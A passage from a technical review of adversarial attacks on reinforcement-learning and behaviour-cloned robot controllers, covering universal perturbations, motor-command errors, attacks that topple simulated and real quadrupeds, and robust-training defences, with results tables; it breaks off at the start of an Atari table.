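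Memory could explain part of this contrast, but probably not most of it. The policy attack in the table above uses the same kind of loss as MAD, and it roughly halved the score of an agent with memory. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated search over attack methods and settings against DreamerV3 on 20 Control Suite tasks. The search found attacks with an average normalised drop of 0.68, while two simpler searches reached 0.32 and 0.35. The search also varied the budget, so these figures aren't comparable with a drop at a fixed 24/255, but they show that DreamerV3 is vulnerable to well-tuned per-frame attacks. MAD was most likely a weak attack in the DreamerV3 test, so the universal perturbation's lead doesn't contradict the theoretical ordering.

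Huang and colleagues' own attack lowered the walker's return to 36 without access to the victim's weights. It trains a network to produce a new perturbation for each frame, guided by a critic that learns from the victim's behaviour under attack. When the critic learned from clean images instead, the return under attack rose to 118. Universal perturbations fitted to clean recordings might likewise be more effective if they were fitted to recordings made under attack.

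Attacks that lower the critic's estimate worked much better on Dreamer-type agents than on PPO agents that act on joint readings. In *ARB4WM*, the value attack was the most damaging of five attacks in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task. One possible reason is that the policy and the critic take the same internal state as input. A pattern that makes the critic estimate value as if the walker had fallen may therefore make the policy act as if it had fallen too.

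Recent work also points to the encoder as the weak part. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, prove that if an encoder gives two different situations the same code, no later prediction step can be right about both. In 77 per cent of cases in their walker test, per-frame perturbations made the learned model prefer a plan meant for a different situation. Retraining the encoder on perturbed images reduced this to 7 per cent.

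### Robot arms that learned from demonstrations

The clearest comparison of universal perturbations with random noise comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated robot arms whose policies were trained by behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions in recorded human demonstrations. These policies have no critic and were trained without rewards or trial and error. As in reinforcement learning, the attacker must find one vector that makes a frozen network fail while the robot keeps reacting to its own mistakes.

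The arms had three tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drinks can into a bin (Can), and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). Each policy received images from two cameras and readings of the arm's position. The attack changed only the images, by up to 16/256, so the effect of false position readings was not tested.

Kalra and colleagues trained the vector by averaging gradients over the demonstrations, much as in the DreamerV3 study, but their loss compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's. The two actions are rarely identical, so the gradient doesn't vanish at δ = 0. This loss is also arguably a better measure of harm than the KL divergence, because the demonstrator's action is known to work.

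They compared five types of policy:

- Vanilla BC predicts one action directly from the current observation.
- LSTM-GMM adds a recurrent memory and predicts a mixture of several likely actions.
- IBC scores many sampled actions and picks the best.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random actions and refines them in steps.
- VQ-BeT uses a transformer to choose from a learned vocabulary of movements.

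Each cell in the table gives the success rate in per cent without a perturbation, under random noise, and under the universal perturbation.

| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97 / 100 / 7 | 76 / 72 / 0 | 50 / 64 / 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 / 41 / 0 | 90 / 83 / 5 | 51 / 41 / 0 |
| IBC | 76 / 76 / 69 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 / 100 / 47 | 97 / 99 / 0 | 96 / 96 / 1 |
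| VQ-BeT | 100 / 100 / 41 | 97 / 93 / 1 | 59 / 68 / 2 |

Diffusion Policy succeeded in 99 per cent of Can trials under noise and in none under the universal perturbation. The noise was uniform between −ε and ε, making it somewhat weaker than a vector at the full budget, but that can't explain a gap of this size. In Can and Square, every policy that could do the task at all failed almost completely under the universal perturbation. In Lift, which tolerates clumsier movements, three policies still succeeded in some trials.

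LSTM-GMM, the policy with a recurrent memory, was the most sensitive to noise, and the universal perturbation reduced its success in Lift to zero, so memory gave no general protection. The running-average argument would not predict protection if each noise pattern stayed fixed for a whole episode.

Kalra and colleagues describe IBC as the most robust type and suggest that its random sampling of actions protects it. The evidence comes from a single task, since IBC could hardly do the other two even without an attack. Diffusion Policy also relies on random sampling, yet its performance collapsed under attack in Can and Square. The attack may suit IBC less well because it worsens the score of the demonstrated action, but IBC can still choose a similar action that works.

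These policies may also be easier to disrupt than a walker trained with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent makes many mistakes in training and learns to recover from some of them, while a cloned policy has seen little except competent demonstrations. PPO or SAC agents therefore may not show drops of the same size. The contrast with noise is more likely to hold for other image-based agents, because it depends mainly on the size of the input.

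### Transfer between policies

A vector computed on one policy often worked on another, and vectors computed on Diffusion Policy transferred best. The table compares the victims' percentage success rates under random noise and under vectors computed on Diffusion Policy.

| Victim | Can, noise | Can, transferred | Square, noise | Square, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 72 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
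| LSTM-GMM | 83 | 11 | 41 | 0 |
| VQ-BeT | 93 | 50 | 68 | 22 |
| Diffusion Policy from another training run | 99 | 0 | 96 | 12 |

Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. Diffusion Policy still succeeded in 87 to 93 per cent of Square trials under vectors from the other four types.

In Lift, the attack often failed against a policy from a different training run of the same algorithm. Vanilla BC succeeded in 7 per cent of trials under a perturbation computed on its own weights and in 77 per cent under one computed on another run's weights. For Diffusion Policy, the success rates were 47 and 97 per cent.

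The noise control also changes the interpretation of one of the study's main results. Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks reduced success by up to 88 per cent in Lift, where a vector from IBC lowered LSTM-GMM's success from 95 to 11 per cent. Noise alone lowered it to 41 per cent, nearly two thirds of the same drop. In Can, by contrast, noise barely affected Vanilla BC, but the transferred vector reduced its success almost to zero.

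All five types use a ResNet-18 to encode images, but each encoder was trained separately with its own policy. Similar features learned by the encoders could explain the transfer, as could the shared demonstrations or the narrow margin for error in Can and Square. Training some of the policies with a different encoder would help separate these explanations. The same test would work for reinforcement learning agents, for which nobody seems to have measured whether a universal perturbation computed on one continuous-control agent's images works on another agent.

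## Motor-command perturbations and tests on simulated legged robots

A universal perturbation of the observation gives the policy a false reading of the robot's posture. An attacker or a faulty motor can instead change the motor command from π(s_t) to π(s_t) + δ, and the policy then observes the true result at the next step. Researchers have tested these command errors on robots simulated in MuJoCo. Others have attacked the observations of simulated four-legged robots, and one group later toppled a real one.

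### How a policy corrects a torque error

The one-dimensional controller from the theory section shows the difference. At each step it removes a fraction k of its distance x from the target. With a constant error δ in the command,

x′ = x − kx + δ

and x settles at δ/k. A constant false reading left the object δ from its target for any stable k. The torque error leaves it 10δ away at k = 0.1 but only δ away at k = 1, so a controller that reacts strongly suppresses more of the error. Some of it always remains, because this controller has to stay off target to produce the push that cancels δ. A policy with memory could in principle learn to cancel a constant error completely.

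Timing matters as much as before. A constant torque error is again the worst case at k = 0.5, but at k = 1.5 an attacker who keeps reversing the error's sign can push the object three times as far as a constant error would.

When an attack perturbs motor commands, the budget ε directly limits the error in each command. Walker2d's commands run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.2 allows an error of up to a tenth of each motor's range. When an attack perturbs sensor readings instead, the change in torque depends on how sharply the policy responds.

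### PPO and TD3 under bounded torque errors

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed an attack on action selection, but it altered the Q-values behind the agent's choice instead of the torques. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, changed the torques directly. They list five attacks, although the first is no perturbation at all:

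- no perturbation
- uniform noise between −ε and ε
- full-budget noise, which sets each motor's error to −ε or +ε at random
- Min-Q, which chooses the δ that minimises Q(s, a + δ)
- Min-OA-Q, which does the same with a more pessimistic critic

The ordinary Q critic assumes that the attack stops after the current step. The pessimistic one assumes that it continues:

Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ · min over δ of Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ)

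Nie and colleagues trained both critics separately for each victim. Both attacks need only the actions the victim chooses, not its weights. The table gives ordinary agents' mean returns over 10 training seeds and 100 episodes. The budget was 0.15 in Ant and 0.2 in the other tasks.

| Task | Victim | None | Uniform noise | Full-budget noise | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2964 | 2429 | 1876 | 540 | −114 |
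| | TD3 | 5548 | 5447 | 4656 | 3435 | 719 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 2511 | 1319 |
| | TD3 | 3953 | 3925 | 3581 | 1938 | 740 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 2713 | 1551 | 1473 |
| | TD3 | 3155 | 2145 | 2134 | 1110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9745 | 8985 | 7661 | 5984 | 2941 |

Under Min-OA-Q, TD3 lost more of its return than PPO in Hopper (80 per cent against 54) and Walker2d (81 against 70), but less in Ant (87 against 104). The gap between the attacked returns is clearly larger than its standard error only in Hopper. Still, this comparison used 10 seeds per algorithm, so it is firmer evidence about TD3 than the earlier comparisons, which used single agents.

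Looking ahead makes an attack much more effective. In Ant, Min-Q cut TD3's return by 38 per cent and Min-OA-Q cut it by 87 per cent. A larger budget also increases the damage. For TD3 in Walker2d, Min-OA-Q removed 37 per cent of the return at ε = 0.1 and 98 per cent at ε = 0.4, where even full-budget noise removed 62 per cent.

None of these attacks holds δ constant, and there seems to be no published test of a constant torque offset on these robots. If every motor's error is either −ε or +ε, there are only 8 possible vectors for Hopper, 64 for Walker2d and 256 for Ant, so an experimenter could easily try them all.

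### Fixed errors in motor strength

The closest existing test is older. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, gave each motor an error that stayed the same for the whole episode, but they multiplied the command instead of adding to it:

a′_i = (1 + δ_i) · a_i

A constant multiplicative perturbation describes a motor that is always, say, 30 per cent too strong. The error disappears when the command is zero and changes direction when the command does, so it doesn't push a joint steadily one way. In the one-dimensional example, the perturbation changes k to k(1 + δ). The object still settles on its target if the loop remains stable, but a 50 per cent error raises k from 1.5 to 2.25, which makes the loop unstable. An additive offset moves the resting point but doesn't affect stability.

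Otomo and colleagues searched for the most damaging perturbation δ by measuring the return directly, averaged over 100 simulated episodes for each candidate. Their best method was differential evolution, which keeps a population of vectors and combines the more damaging ones. For Ant, which has eight joints, they used 120 vectors, so each generation took 12,000 episodes.

Motor-command errors significantly reduced the return of a PPO agent in Ant when the limit on their size was 30 per cent or more. With a limit of 50 per cent, differential evolution found a perturbation that strongly affected three legs and spared the fourth, which unbalanced the gait and tended to make the robot fall. The same method found nothing that harmed the Humanoid agent, even at 50 per cent. Otomo and colleagues suggest that this agent fell often during training and so learned to avoid falling. The search may also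 have missed a damaging perturbation, since differential evolution did no better than random search on Humanoid.

The search method is the part of this work that is useful for studying universal observation perturbations. Searching for a fixed false reading on Walker2d, which has 17 readings, would involve as many unknowns as searching for a perturbation to the commands for Humanoid's 17 joints.

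Ayabe, Otomo and Kera (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, found that legged agents trained only on recorded data were more vulnerable to torque errors than agents trained by trial and error. Ayabe and Kera (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, then reduced that vulnerability with further training under perturbed actions.

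### STAR on two simulated quadrupeds

Most work on models of commercial robots has attacked controllers by feeding them false readings. Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO controllers for two quadrupeds, Aliengo and ANYmal, in the RaiSim simulator. Each controller received 34 readings and set 12 joints, 100 times a second. Episodes lasted at most four seconds and ended early if anything but a foot touched the ground.

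The STAR attack takes the direction of each error from the sign of a gradient, as FGSM does. A second network, trained to lower the victim's reward, identifies the most important readings at each step and gives them a larger share of the error budget. The table compares STAR with noise, FGSM and DI²-FGSM. DI²-FGSM is a repeated version of FGSM and was the strongest competitor by reward. Each row covers 20 trials.

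| Robot and budget | Perturbation | Reward per step | Speed (m/s) | Falls per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo, 0.025 | None | 0.941 | 3.777 | 0.464 |
| | Random noise | 0.927 | 3.754 | 0.491 |
| | FGSM | 0.819 | 3.596 | 0.779 |
| | DI²-FGSM | 0.674 | 3.404 | 1.225 |
| | STAR | 0.622 | 3.268 | 1.420 |
| ANYmal, 0.1 | None | 1.141 | 3.973 | 0.025 |
| | Random noise | 1.128 | 3.958 | 0.029 |
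| | FGSM | 0.947 | 3.607 | 0.330 |
| | DI²-FGSM | 0.782 | 3.233 | 0.620 |
| | STAR | 0.714 | 3.053 | 0.746 |

On Aliengo, STAR lowered the reward per step by 33.9 per cent and the speed by 13.5 per cent. On ANYmal, the drops were 37.4 and 23.2 per cent, calculated from the paper's table. The paper wrongly gives 45.4 and 24.4 per cent, which match its table only if the losses on ANYmal are divided by Aliengo's unattacked values.

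STAR concentrated its perturbations on readings of the body's orientation and the front legs, and their size rose and fell in a regular rhythm that may follow the stride. A fixed vector could target the same readings but could not reproduce the rhythm. How much of the damage depends on the rhythm is unknown.

### Flat, hilly and obstructed ground

AGMR, a related attack from the same group, automatically adjusts how it divides its budget. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on ANYmal over three kinds of ground, with a budget of 0.125 and 10 episodes per condition.

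| Ground | Perturbation | Reward per step | Speed (m/s) | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0.975 | 3.700 | 0 |
| | Random noise | 0.967 | 3.693 | 0 |
| | DI²-FGSM | 0.777 | 2.852 | 4 |
| | AGMR | 0.623 | 2.156 | 4 |
| Hill | None | 0.920 | 3.669 | 0 |
| | Random noise | 0.903 | 3.619 | 1 |
| | DI²-FGSM | 0.769 | 2.835 | 2 |
| | AGMR | 0.698 | 2.401 | 3 |
| Obstacles | None | 0.881 | 3.578 | 0 |
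| | Random noise | 0.872 | 3.569 | 0 |
| | DI²-FGSM | 0.605 | 2.691 | 2 |
| | AGMR | 0.486 | 2.311 | 3 |

AGMR lowered the reward most on every surface without using its full perturbation budget, ε. Under the published formula, it perturbs the readings it treats as critical by 50 to 73 per cent of ε and the rest by 27 to 50 per cent.

The samples are small, though. On flat ground, AGMR's lead over DI²-FGSM in reward is only about 1.3 standard errors. The difference of four falls to none could also be due to chance. If the attack had no effect, four falls in 20 runs would all land in the same group of 10 about 9 per cent of the time. The results also don't show that rough ground makes the attack more dangerous, since the most falls happened on flat ground.

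### Toppling a real quadruped

The main hardware evidence comes from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to make ANYmal fall. The network lost a point for every step the robot survived and earned small rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. A further penalty kept the attack smooth; without it, the network switched abruptly between extremes.

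The first tests were in simulation, against a simple controller that could not see the terrain, and allowed pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The learned attack toppled the robot every time, while four standard tests caused no falls in 1000 trials. One of the four applied a random constant push, which is the nearest thing in the legged-robot studies to a fixed random vector, but nobody searched for the worst constant push within the force limit. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to make the robot fall, using a joystick for five minutes each, and three succeeded.

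The second target was a much stronger controller, which had walked through underground courses in a robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The attacker could now do three things:

- change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second
- falsify the body's orientation by up to 3 degrees
- push each foot with up to 15 newtons

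Each quantity could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. This kind of limit on how fast δ can change was proposed earlier for measuring how much effectiveness an attack loses when its perturbation is kept fixed, but Shi and colleagues did not vary the limit.

In simulation, no single kind of attack toppled the robot using this controller, but any two kinds together did. A changing orientation error of up to 3 degrees did not topple it on its own, so a constant error within the same limit probably wouldn't either.

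On the real robot, Shi and colleagues combined false orientation readings with adversarial commands but left out the pushes, which they could not reproduce accurately. As the simulation predicted, the attack worked with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and failed when the errors were scaled down to 2. An automatic stop protected the robot before it hit the ground. Errors of this size are realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor floors, but it is less realistic for them to be coordinated with bad commands.

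The weakness can also affect controllers that don't use neural networks. In simulation, a learned attack toppled a Unitree A1 quadruped under model predictive control, which plans movements from explicit equations. STAR and AGMR came later but were tested only in simulation, so they add no evidence from physical robots.

### Do falls and speed tell the same story as return?

Fall rate, speed and reward usually get worse together, but by such different amounts that none can substitute for the others. On Aliengo, for example, STAR reduced speed by 13.5 per cent but tripled the fall rate.

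Part of the difference comes from the reward formula. In both RaiSim studies, each step earns 0.3 times the forward speed (capped at 4 metres per second) minus a penalty for torque. When STAR attacked Aliengo, the speed term fell from about 1.13 to 0.98 and the penalty rose from about 0.19 to 0.36, so the higher torque penalty accounted for slightly more than half of the lost reward. Under AGMR on flat ground, the penalty fell from about 0.14 to 0.02, so the robot lost a smaller share of its reward (36 per cent) than of its speed (42 per cent).

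The published reward per step also leaves out episode length, but the fall rate f allows a rough correction. If a share P of episodes end in a fall and the mean length is L steps, then f = P/L. Episodes without a fall last 400 steps, so L is at least 400(1 − P), and therefore

P ≥ 400f / (1 + 400f)

For Aliengo without an attack, this gives at least 65 per cent. The victim already walked poorly, with episodes averaging between 140 and 215 steps. Under STAR, they averaged 60 to 70. Multiplying episode length by reward per step gives a 67 to 82 per cent loss of return, roughly 2 to 2.4 times the published 33.9 per cent. The same calculation for ANYmal gives 77 to 84 per cent.

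Average speed can also mislead. AGMR's mean speed on flat ground is 2.156 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1.482. Six runs at about 3.4 metres per second and four at about 0.3 that ended in falls would produce both numbers, and the robot would then have hardly slowed down unless it fell.

Shi and colleagues provide the clearest case of an attack that reduces return without causing falls. An attacker trained only to minimise the victim's reward failed to topple the simple controller. That robot received zero reward after a fall but negative reward for bad walking, so the attacker lowered the return further by keeping it upright but walking badly. In Hopper or Walker2d the incentive is reversed, because a fall stops the positive rewards. Searching for the universal perturbation with the lowest return would therefore tend to find falls in those tasks, but on a robot with a different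 reward, the search could miss the perturbation most likely to topple it.

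## Does robust training protect against fixed perturbations?

Researchers have retrained many of these agents with defences, and the results help show what made the ordinary agents vulnerable. If an agent trained to react more smoothly keeps its return under attack, then sharp reactions were part of the problem. However, none of the MuJoCo training studies below tested its agents against a fixed vector, so they provide only indirect evidence about universal perturbations.

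### The smoothing penalty in SA-PPO

SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to PPO's training objective. They justify it by their bound on the lost value, which shrinks as the policy's reactions become smoother. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in the simulator and records the states it visits, as in ordinary PPO.
2. For each state s, the algorithm searches the ε-ball for the false reading ŝ that moves the policy's mean action μ furthest.
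3. It adds up the resulting shifts, measured against the policy's own randomness Σ:

R = ½ Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

4. It updates the policy to earn more reward and to make κ · R smaller, where κ is a weight between 0.003 and 1 that the experimenters tuned.

Step 2 is the same search as the MAD attack. One version of SA-PPO runs it as the attack does, using gradient steps with noise added to each step. The other version replaces each non-linear unit of the network with linear bounds, which gives an upper bound on the true maximum. Reducing this upper bound also limits the true maximum.

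The table shows the results with the budgets used earlier (0.075 in Hopper and Humanoid, 0.05 in Walker2d). The lowest return is the minimum across the five attacks available in 2020. For ordinary PPO, it was 734, 914 and 884 in the three environments.

| Task | Version of SA-PPO | Natural return | Under MAD | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Noisy gradient | 3523 | 2997 | 1403 |
| | Linear bounds | 3704 | 3443 | 1224 |
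| Walker2d | Noisy gradient | 4912 | 4756 | 2468 |
| | Linear bounds | 4487 | 4343 | 2076 |
| Humanoid | Noisy gradient | 6624 | 6586 | 6074 |
| | Linear bounds | 6401 | 6380 | 4690 |

In Humanoid, most of the problem seems to have been how sensitive the agent's actions were to perturbation, since the noisy-gradient version lost only 8 per cent of its return under the worst attack. In Hopper, MAD, which searches for the largest change in action, removed 15 per cent of the smoothed agent's return, but Robust Sarsa removed 60 per cent. The smoothed agent remains vulnerable to small changes in action that happen to be harmful, which a penalty on size alone does not target.

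The same paper tried the more obvious defence of attacking the agent while it learns. An attack that minimised V(s + δ) during half or all of the training steps left the agents performing very poorly. With half the steps under attack, the natural return was 174 in Hopper, −11 in Walker2d and 234 in Humanoid. The same kind of attack reduced a trained Walker2d agent's return by less than 1 per cent, so an attack can severely impair learning even if it has little effect at test time.

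SA-DDPG applies the idea to deterministic policies by penalising the largest distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂. With linear bounds, it raised the lowest return from 142 to 1820 in Ant, from 606 to 1202 in Hopper and from 790 to 1986 in Walker2d. The natural return in Walker2d also rose, from 1870 to 4540.

Later attacks have lowered these figures. Li and colleagues trained 17 new SA-PPO agents per task and reported the median one. In Walker2d, the learned attacker PA-AD reduced the median agent's return from 4875 to 997, while an ordinary agent's return under attack was 336. Smoothing still helped, but much less than the 2020 results suggested.

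### Why smoothing may do less against a constant offset

A smoother policy reacts less to both false and true readings, and these two effects can cancel when the error is constant. The one-dimensional controller from the theory section, which removes a fraction k of the distance it reads at each step, shows how.

A reading error of ε changes this controller's action by kε, so training with a penalty on the squared change lowers k. Suppose k falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The penalty falls to a ninth, and the largest displacement that a changing perturbation can cause falls from 3ε to ε. A constant offset of ε displaces the object by ε both before and after training. Tests with per-step attacks would therefore show a threefold improvement even though a test with a fixed vector would show none.

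Smoothing further, to k = 0.1, still leaves the constant offset's effect at ε. The controller also then needs 22 steps to remove 90 per cent of a real error, compared with four at k = 0.5. A robot that corrected its balance that slowly would probably lose natural return.

This example is linear, but a walking robot's fall isn't. A fixed vector may topple a robot because the network responds sharply in a few postures, and smoothing the network should help in that case. The return under the strongest per-step attack is also a lower bound on the return under any fixed vector within the same budget, although experimenters never know that they have found the strongest attack.

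### Training against an adversary

Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate a limitation of smoothing with a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The wide bridge is better in fog, but a penalty on sudden changes of action gives the traveller no reason to take it. For a walking robot, the equivalent of the wide bridge might be a slower gait with more margin before a fall, which would also help against a constant offset.

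ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, freezes the agent and trains an SA-RL attacker against it, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent to earn reward despite the attacks, and repeats. The agent and attacker each need their own experience in the simulator, so training takes roughly twice as many steps.

Worst-case-aware training (WocaR) avoids the second learner. It adds a critic that estimates the return if false readings keep provoking the worst action they can:

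Q_worst(s, a) = r + γ · min over a′ of Q_worst(s′, a′)

Here a′ ranges over the actions the policy could take under some permitted perturbation of its observation of s′. The algorithm estimates that range from the network, then trains the policy on a mixture of this critic and the ordinary one.

VALT (virtual alternative training), which Nakanishi and colleagues designed for SAC, rests on a symmetry. The adversary's value function is the agent's value function under attack with the sign reversed, and SAC can learn that anyway. One version, VALT-SOFT, draws false readings s̃ with probability

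ν(s̃ | s) ∝ p(s̃ | s) · exp(−V(s, s̃) / α)

where p is uniform over the ε-ball and V(s, s̃) is the value, in the true state s, of acting on the reading s̃. If two readings have values of 400 and 380 and α is 10, the adversary picks the worse one e², or about 7.4, times as often. The other version, VALT-EPS, uses the worst reading that a gradient search can find with a set probability, and a random one otherwise.

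The next table gives the natural return and the lowest return under attack, from 20 episodes with the median training seed. The ATLA and VALT agents also had the smoothing penalty, except in Walker2d.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5917 / −128 | 3018 / 871 | 3895 / 540 | 5628 / −404 |
| PPO with smoothing | 5613 / 2839 | 3617 / 1528 | 4323 / 281 | 5543 / 3196 |
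| ATLA (PPO) | 5082 / 3504 | 3484 / 1806 | 3948 / 2359 | 5433 / 2408 |
| WocaR (PPO) | 4388 / 1566 | 3689 / 1575 | 4579 / 3791 | 5501 / −637 |
| SAC | 10985 / −51 | 3199 / 2979 | 5866 / 337 | 6583 / −1953 |
| SAC with smoothing | 6350 / 2026 | 3237 / 2947 | 5840 / 5180 | 6790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS (SAC) | 6027 / 4647 | 3297 / 3212 | 5901 / 3442 | 6332 / 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT (SAC) | 5881 / 3584 | 3228 / 2986 | 5604 / 4981 | 6719 / 2757 |

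No method is best in every environment. WocaR is the best PPO method in Walker2d and the worst in Ant, where it does no better than ordinary PPO. For SAC, smoothing alone is enough in Walker2d, and VALT has an advantage only in HalfCheetah and Ant. VALT needs 0.5 to 3 million training steps, compared with 10 to 20 million for ATLA.

All these figures may depend heavily on how the attack was trained. Smoothed PPO's mean score of 281 in Walker2d comes from a version of PA-AD trained with SAC, while the version trained with PPO left the same agent with 3967. Testing with only the PPO versions of the attacks would have made this agent look robust. The standard deviation under the SAC version was 898, and 19 early falls at about 75 plus one full run at about 4200 would produce both the mean and the spread.

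Protection can also depend on which attacker the agent was trained against. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* replaced ATLA's adversary with PA-AD and found that the resulting agents did much better against PA-AD and slightly worse against SA-RL. It concludes that they are generally more robust. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, though, the agents trained against PA-AD had a lower worst-case return than ATLA's in every task except Ant.

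None of these methods requires the error to persist from one step to the next. An ATLA adversary could learn a nearly constant vector if that did the most damage, but it doesn't have to. To train for a miscalibrated sensor, an experimenter could draw one δ at the start of each training episode and hold it fixed throughout. A policy with memory might then learn to estimate δ and subtract it, while a policy that receives only the current observation could at best learn a gait that tolerates the offset.

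### What robustness costs in natural return

The table's largest loss of reward from robust training without an attack is in HalfCheetah, where ordinary SAC scored 10,985 and VALT-EPS scored 6027, 45 per cent less. Random noise reduced the ordinary agent's score to 6411, which is still above the 5900 that VALT-EPS scored under the same noise. The defence therefore helps only against perturbations more damaging than random noise. If the most damaging fixed vector left the ordinary agent with more than about 6000, the engineer would have been better off without VALT.

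Li and colleagues measured how much performance PPO loses with robust training. They compared ordinary training with their method ARPO, which maximises the return under the strongest adversary it can find. They then developed a compromise, BARPO, whose PPO version is BAR-PPO. Each table cell gives the natural return and the lowest return over six attacks.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | ARPO | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
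|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3518 / 1286 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4875 / 997 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4780 / 1443 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5367 / 2355 | 5024 / 2825 |

ARPO lost between 32 and 72 per cent of the natural return. Its relative drop in Ant was only 4 per cent, but BAR-PPO had a higher return there under its worst attack than ARPO had with no attack.

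Li and colleagues argue that robust training lowers performance because it makes good policies harder to find, not because robustness and performance conflict as goals. Training improves a policy through small steps that raise the objective. A strong adversary lowers the objective wherever the policy is fragile, which creates low-scoring regions between good policies, so training can stop at a poor local optimum. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened for about a third of the starting policies.

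BARPO weakens the training adversary by having it maximise the change in the action distribution, as MAD does, rather than minimise the return. This change alone raised ARPO's natural return by 75 to 156 per cent and its worst-case return by 4 per cent in Hopper and 61 to 209 per cent elsewhere. BAR-PPO also mixes in the ordinary objective. Its lead over SA-PPO is within sampling error in Hopper but large in Walker2d.

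The theoretical half of the argument is harder to apply to walking robots because it assumes that no permitted false reading changes the best action. In Walker2d, the best action consists of six torques that depend on 17 readings, so the sets of readings that share exactly the same best torques would typically form an 11-dimensional surface. The ε-ball is a 17-dimensional box around the true readings, and most of it lies off that surface. Some conflict between the two goals may therefore be real, even if poor optimisation explains most of what ARPO lost.

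*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* suggests that a smoothness penalty may also reduce performance by limiting what the network can express, particularly when the perturbation budget is large. This would fit HalfCheetah, where smoothing alone lowered SAC's score from 10,985 to 6,350, since very fast running may depend on sharp reactions.

But in several cases there was no cost at all. SA-PPO's natural return in Humanoid was 26 per cent higher than that of ordinary PPO. Against perturbed motor commands, Nie and colleagues trained TD3 with both an ordinary critic and a pessimistic one that expects the attack to continue. When the two critics' gradients g₁ and g₂ point in conflicting directions, their method, OA-TD3, removes the conflicting part of each:

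g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂, and likewise for g₂

OA-TD3 earned higher returns than TD3 in Ant, Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, both without an attack and under the strongest attack. In Ant, for example, it earned 6228 without an attack, compared with 5548 for TD3, and 2853 under the strongest attack, compared with 719. An older method that trains the agent alongside an action attacker earned only 705 in Ant without any attack.

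Whether OA-TD3 is more robust than TD3 in HalfCheetah also depends on the measure. Under the strongest attack, OA-TD3's return fell from 12,088 to 3228, a drop of 73 per cent, while TD3's fell from 9745 to 2941, a drop of 70 per cent. OA-TD3 therefore had the higher return with and without the attack, but the larger relative drop.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

BARPO weakens the adversary by the same rule everywhere. Schott and colleagues instead adjust the size of the perturbation to the state the robot is in, because an error that is harmless on a wide path can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. They call an attack reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

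Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_normal − Q_worst)

Q_normal is the value without an attack, and Q_worst is the value under the strongest permitted attack. If Q_normal is 10,000, Q_worst is 0 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a value of at least 6,000.

A learned critic estimates the value for each size of perturbation, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the adapted policy. At every step, the algorithm tries 40 sizes and takes the largest that satisfies the condition, η*. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with 99 per cent of its mass below η*. The average draw is η*/4.6, so most of the training attacks are much weaker than the condition allows.

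Schott and colleagues applied this to a SAC agent that had trained in HalfCheetah for 20 million steps, then trained it for another 30 million under attack. In their graphs of the returns, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 held up over the whole range of test sizes, and 0.6 was best. The 0.6 agent did better than agents trained with uniformly random sizes, both with and without an attack. Agents trained at a single size sometimes beat it slightly at that size, but did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

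All the test perturbations changed with the observation, so none of the tests used a fixed vector. An agent that tolerates a range of perturbation sizes is still a better candidate for a fixed-vector test than one trained at a single ε, because the size of a miscalibrated sensor's error is unknown in advance.

### Defended agents under universal perturbations in Atari

Tekgul and colleagues attacked defended agents with universal perturbations, but only in Atari games. They tested two defences on DQN agents playing Pong and Freeway. One was the DQN version of the smoothing penalty. The other, Visual Foresight, predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, and acts on the prediction if the real frame looks tampered with. The table gives mean scores over 10 episodes under a universal perturbation that is the same for every frame.

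| Game | ε | No defence | Smoothing | Visual Foresight |
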